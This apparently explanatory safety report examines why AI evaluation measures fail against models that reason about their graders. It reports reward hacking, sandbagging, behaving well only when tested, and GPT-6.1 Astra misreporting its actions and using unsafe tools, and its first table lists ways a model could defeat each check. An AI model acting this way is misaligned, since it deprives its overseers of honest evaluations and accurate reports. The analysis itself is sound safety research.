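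METR similarly finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR partly credits this openness to OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

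### Which remedies assume that the optimizer doesn't reason

Remedies from machine learning mostly assume an optimizer that pursues the score without taking into account how it is produced. People in schools, banks and hospitals have always thought about how others measure them, so remedies from public institutions rely less on this assumption.

| Remedy | Does it assume an optimizer that doesn't reason about its measurement? | What a reasoning optimizer can do |
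|---|---|---|
| Averaging or cautious scoring | Mostly | Make claims that none of the graders can check |
| Penalizing unfamiliar answers | Mostly | Put a false claim in an ordinary-looking answer |
| Hidden tests of ability | Partly | Underperform on purpose, or look for the answers |
| Hidden tests of behaviour | Yes | Behave well whenever it suspects a test |
| Random checks | No, if checked and unchecked cases look the same | Take the risk if the penalty is small |
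| Replacing a test | Partly | Recognize the new test as a test |
| Refreshing a reward model | Partly | Use exploits that the judges also miss |

A model can't pass a sound test of ability just by knowing that it is being tested, because it still has to solve the problems. But a model that is honest only when tested gets full marks on a test of honesty. Hidden tests therefore remain more useful for measuring a model's ability than its behaviour.

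Random checks still work on optimizers that reason, because they were designed for people who weigh the chance of being caught. They fail if a model can tell the checked cases from the others. Developers can make the cases harder to tell apart by building tests from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its simulated coding tasks. The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues is designed to detect a model that reasons about its grader, but it requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator usually can't use it without the developer's help.

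### A race between wear and revision

Even if every measure eventually fails, a designer can stay ahead by replacing measures in time. Suppose a measure introduced today stays valid for 12 months, one introduced a year from now for 6, and so on, halving each year. If a replacement takes 3 months to build, a measure introduced two years from now will last exactly as long as it takes to build the next one.

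The last two columns of the table show what happens if revision also gets faster. In one, revision time halves every year. In the other, one of the 3 months is human checking, which never gets shorter, and only the rest halves. All figures are in months.

| Years from now | New measure stays valid for | Revision, constant | Revision, halving | Revision, with a month of human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
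| 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.13 |

If the time needed to revise a measure shrinks at the same rate as the time the measure stays useful, the two never become equal. If each revision still needs a month of human checking, they become equal after about 3.3 years.

If a designer starts on the next measure as soon as she introduces the current one, she always has a valid measure until measures fail as fast as she can build them. If she waits until the current measure fails, she has no valid measure for 3 of the first 15 months and, after two years, for half the time, even if she notices each failure at once.

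In general, if a measure's valid period starts at L months and halves every H years, and revision takes a constant R months, the valid period shrinks to the revision time after H × log₂(L/R) years. Doubling the speed of revision, such as by having two teams alternate, adds only one year in this example. If the valid period halves every two years instead of every year, the shrinking takes four years instead of two. Slowing the optimizer therefore helps more in the long run than a one-time improvement in revising measures.

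The yearly halving is an assumption. The lifetimes of the AI benchmarks discussed earlier can't confirm it, because they mostly show how quickly models reach a ceiling rather than how quickly they learn to game a measure.

The decline may also be sudden. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial analysis to support it, that beyond some level of capability, agents stop gaming the evaluation from within and begin to degrade the evaluation system itself. A measure could then fail well before a smooth curve would predict.

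### How far AI can speed up the revision

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattering users, in small open-weight models.

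For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model with it, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that did not raise the score on every benchmark scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark stayed hidden from them completely.

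The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which is good evidence for using several different measures. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged methods was among those they reported as best, but they caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

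A smaller experiment used a weaker model to improve a stronger one, which is closer to what developers would need. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Both scores come from an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke misbehaviour. The agent was optimizing for that audit's score.

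This work speeds up only part of the revision process, because the agents fixed failures for which people had already built benchmarks. Chen and colleagues identify unknown and rare failures as a problem, since the agents have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

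Discovering a failure may take longer than fixing it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests of the behaviour, including a security exercise that has no permitted solution. If a designer in the example above needed three months to notice a failure and then another three to revise the measure, she would have no valid measure for 6 of the first 18 months.

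Delay may still be enough in some cases, because a measure only has to stay valid until the decision that depends on it. A developer who uses a new test to judge one release may need it to stay valid for a month, and in the example it takes about three and a half years before new measures last less than that. The delay is useful only if researchers spend it finding checks that stay valid longer. Hobbhahn also describes the present as a closing window for understanding and preventing scheming.

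### Limiting the optimizer as well

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, developers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the policies or controlling the optimization, unless they stop optimizing rewards. One alternative they mention is a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of ordinary answers instead of taking the single best. This makes any answer at most ten times as likely as it is among ordinary answers, so an exploit that occurs once in a billion ordinary answers would occur at most once in a hundred million.

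The limit holds even if the proxies are badly wrong, but it restricts how much a good proxy can improve the answers. It also assumes that the ordinary answers are mostly honest. If the model that writes them already reasons about its grader, exploits may be common before any selection, and a quantilizer could make them up to ten times as common.

Refusing to release a model is a different kind of limit, because it depends on the tests. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at complex tasks and gave up on them less often, but it sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing safety and alignment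 as involving a trade-off.

The case shows that internal tests can still detect a serious regression in a frontier model and lead a company to act on it. The tests caught Astra misreporting its actions, but a model that did so only when it found no signs of being checked could have passed them.
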